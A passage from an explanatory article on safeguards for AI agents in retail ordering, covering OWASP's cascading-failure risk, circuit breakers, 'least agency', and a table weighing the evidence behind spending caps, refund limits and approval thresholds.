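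OWASP, a software security non-profit, lists cascading failures among the ten main risks for AI agents. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI08* summarises the entry, which includes failures that reinforce themselves when agents rely on one another's output. The summary recommends boundaries between agents and a circuit breaker between the agent that plans and the one that acts. For a shop, that would mean checking the forecast before an order is placed. PointGuard AI sells circuit breakers, but the advice doesn't depend on its product. OWASP also promotes "least agency", which TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* explains as giving agents only the autonomy they need for a safe, limited task. For instance, an agent that compares quotes couldn't place an order.

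### Which measures have evidence behind them?

The Australian reports don't claim to have tested these safeguards in business. The 2025 report covers only the analysis of risks and proposes no remedies. The 2026 report offers controls that "could in principle" address each failure and leaves companies to weigh the costs. The evidence from the rest of the literature is uneven:

| Measure | Best evidence so far |
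|---|---|
| Spending caps for ordering agents | Repeated simulations |
| Sharing customer sales data | Repeated simulations |
| Weaker corrections when results are late | Theory and simulations |
| Returning to an earlier version of a prompt | One study of clinical notes |
| Checking price and delivery time before quoting | One shop, without a control group |
| Refund limits outside the model | A vendor's demonstration |
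| Loop breakers, approval thresholds and transaction delays for agents | Recommendations |

Some recommendations need less evidence than others. Companies don't need a trial to know that working software with a cap of 200 will block an order for 300. But they don't know how often the cap will block a mistake rather than a real need, or whether buyers still read the hundredth request of the day.

A large retailer could find out by comparing products with and without the limits over a season and adding up lost sales, waste and staff time. It should assign the limits by supplier rather than by product. Otherwise a supplier's agent might react to an unlimited order by warning of shortages across its whole range, and the products with limits would become part of the same feedback loop.
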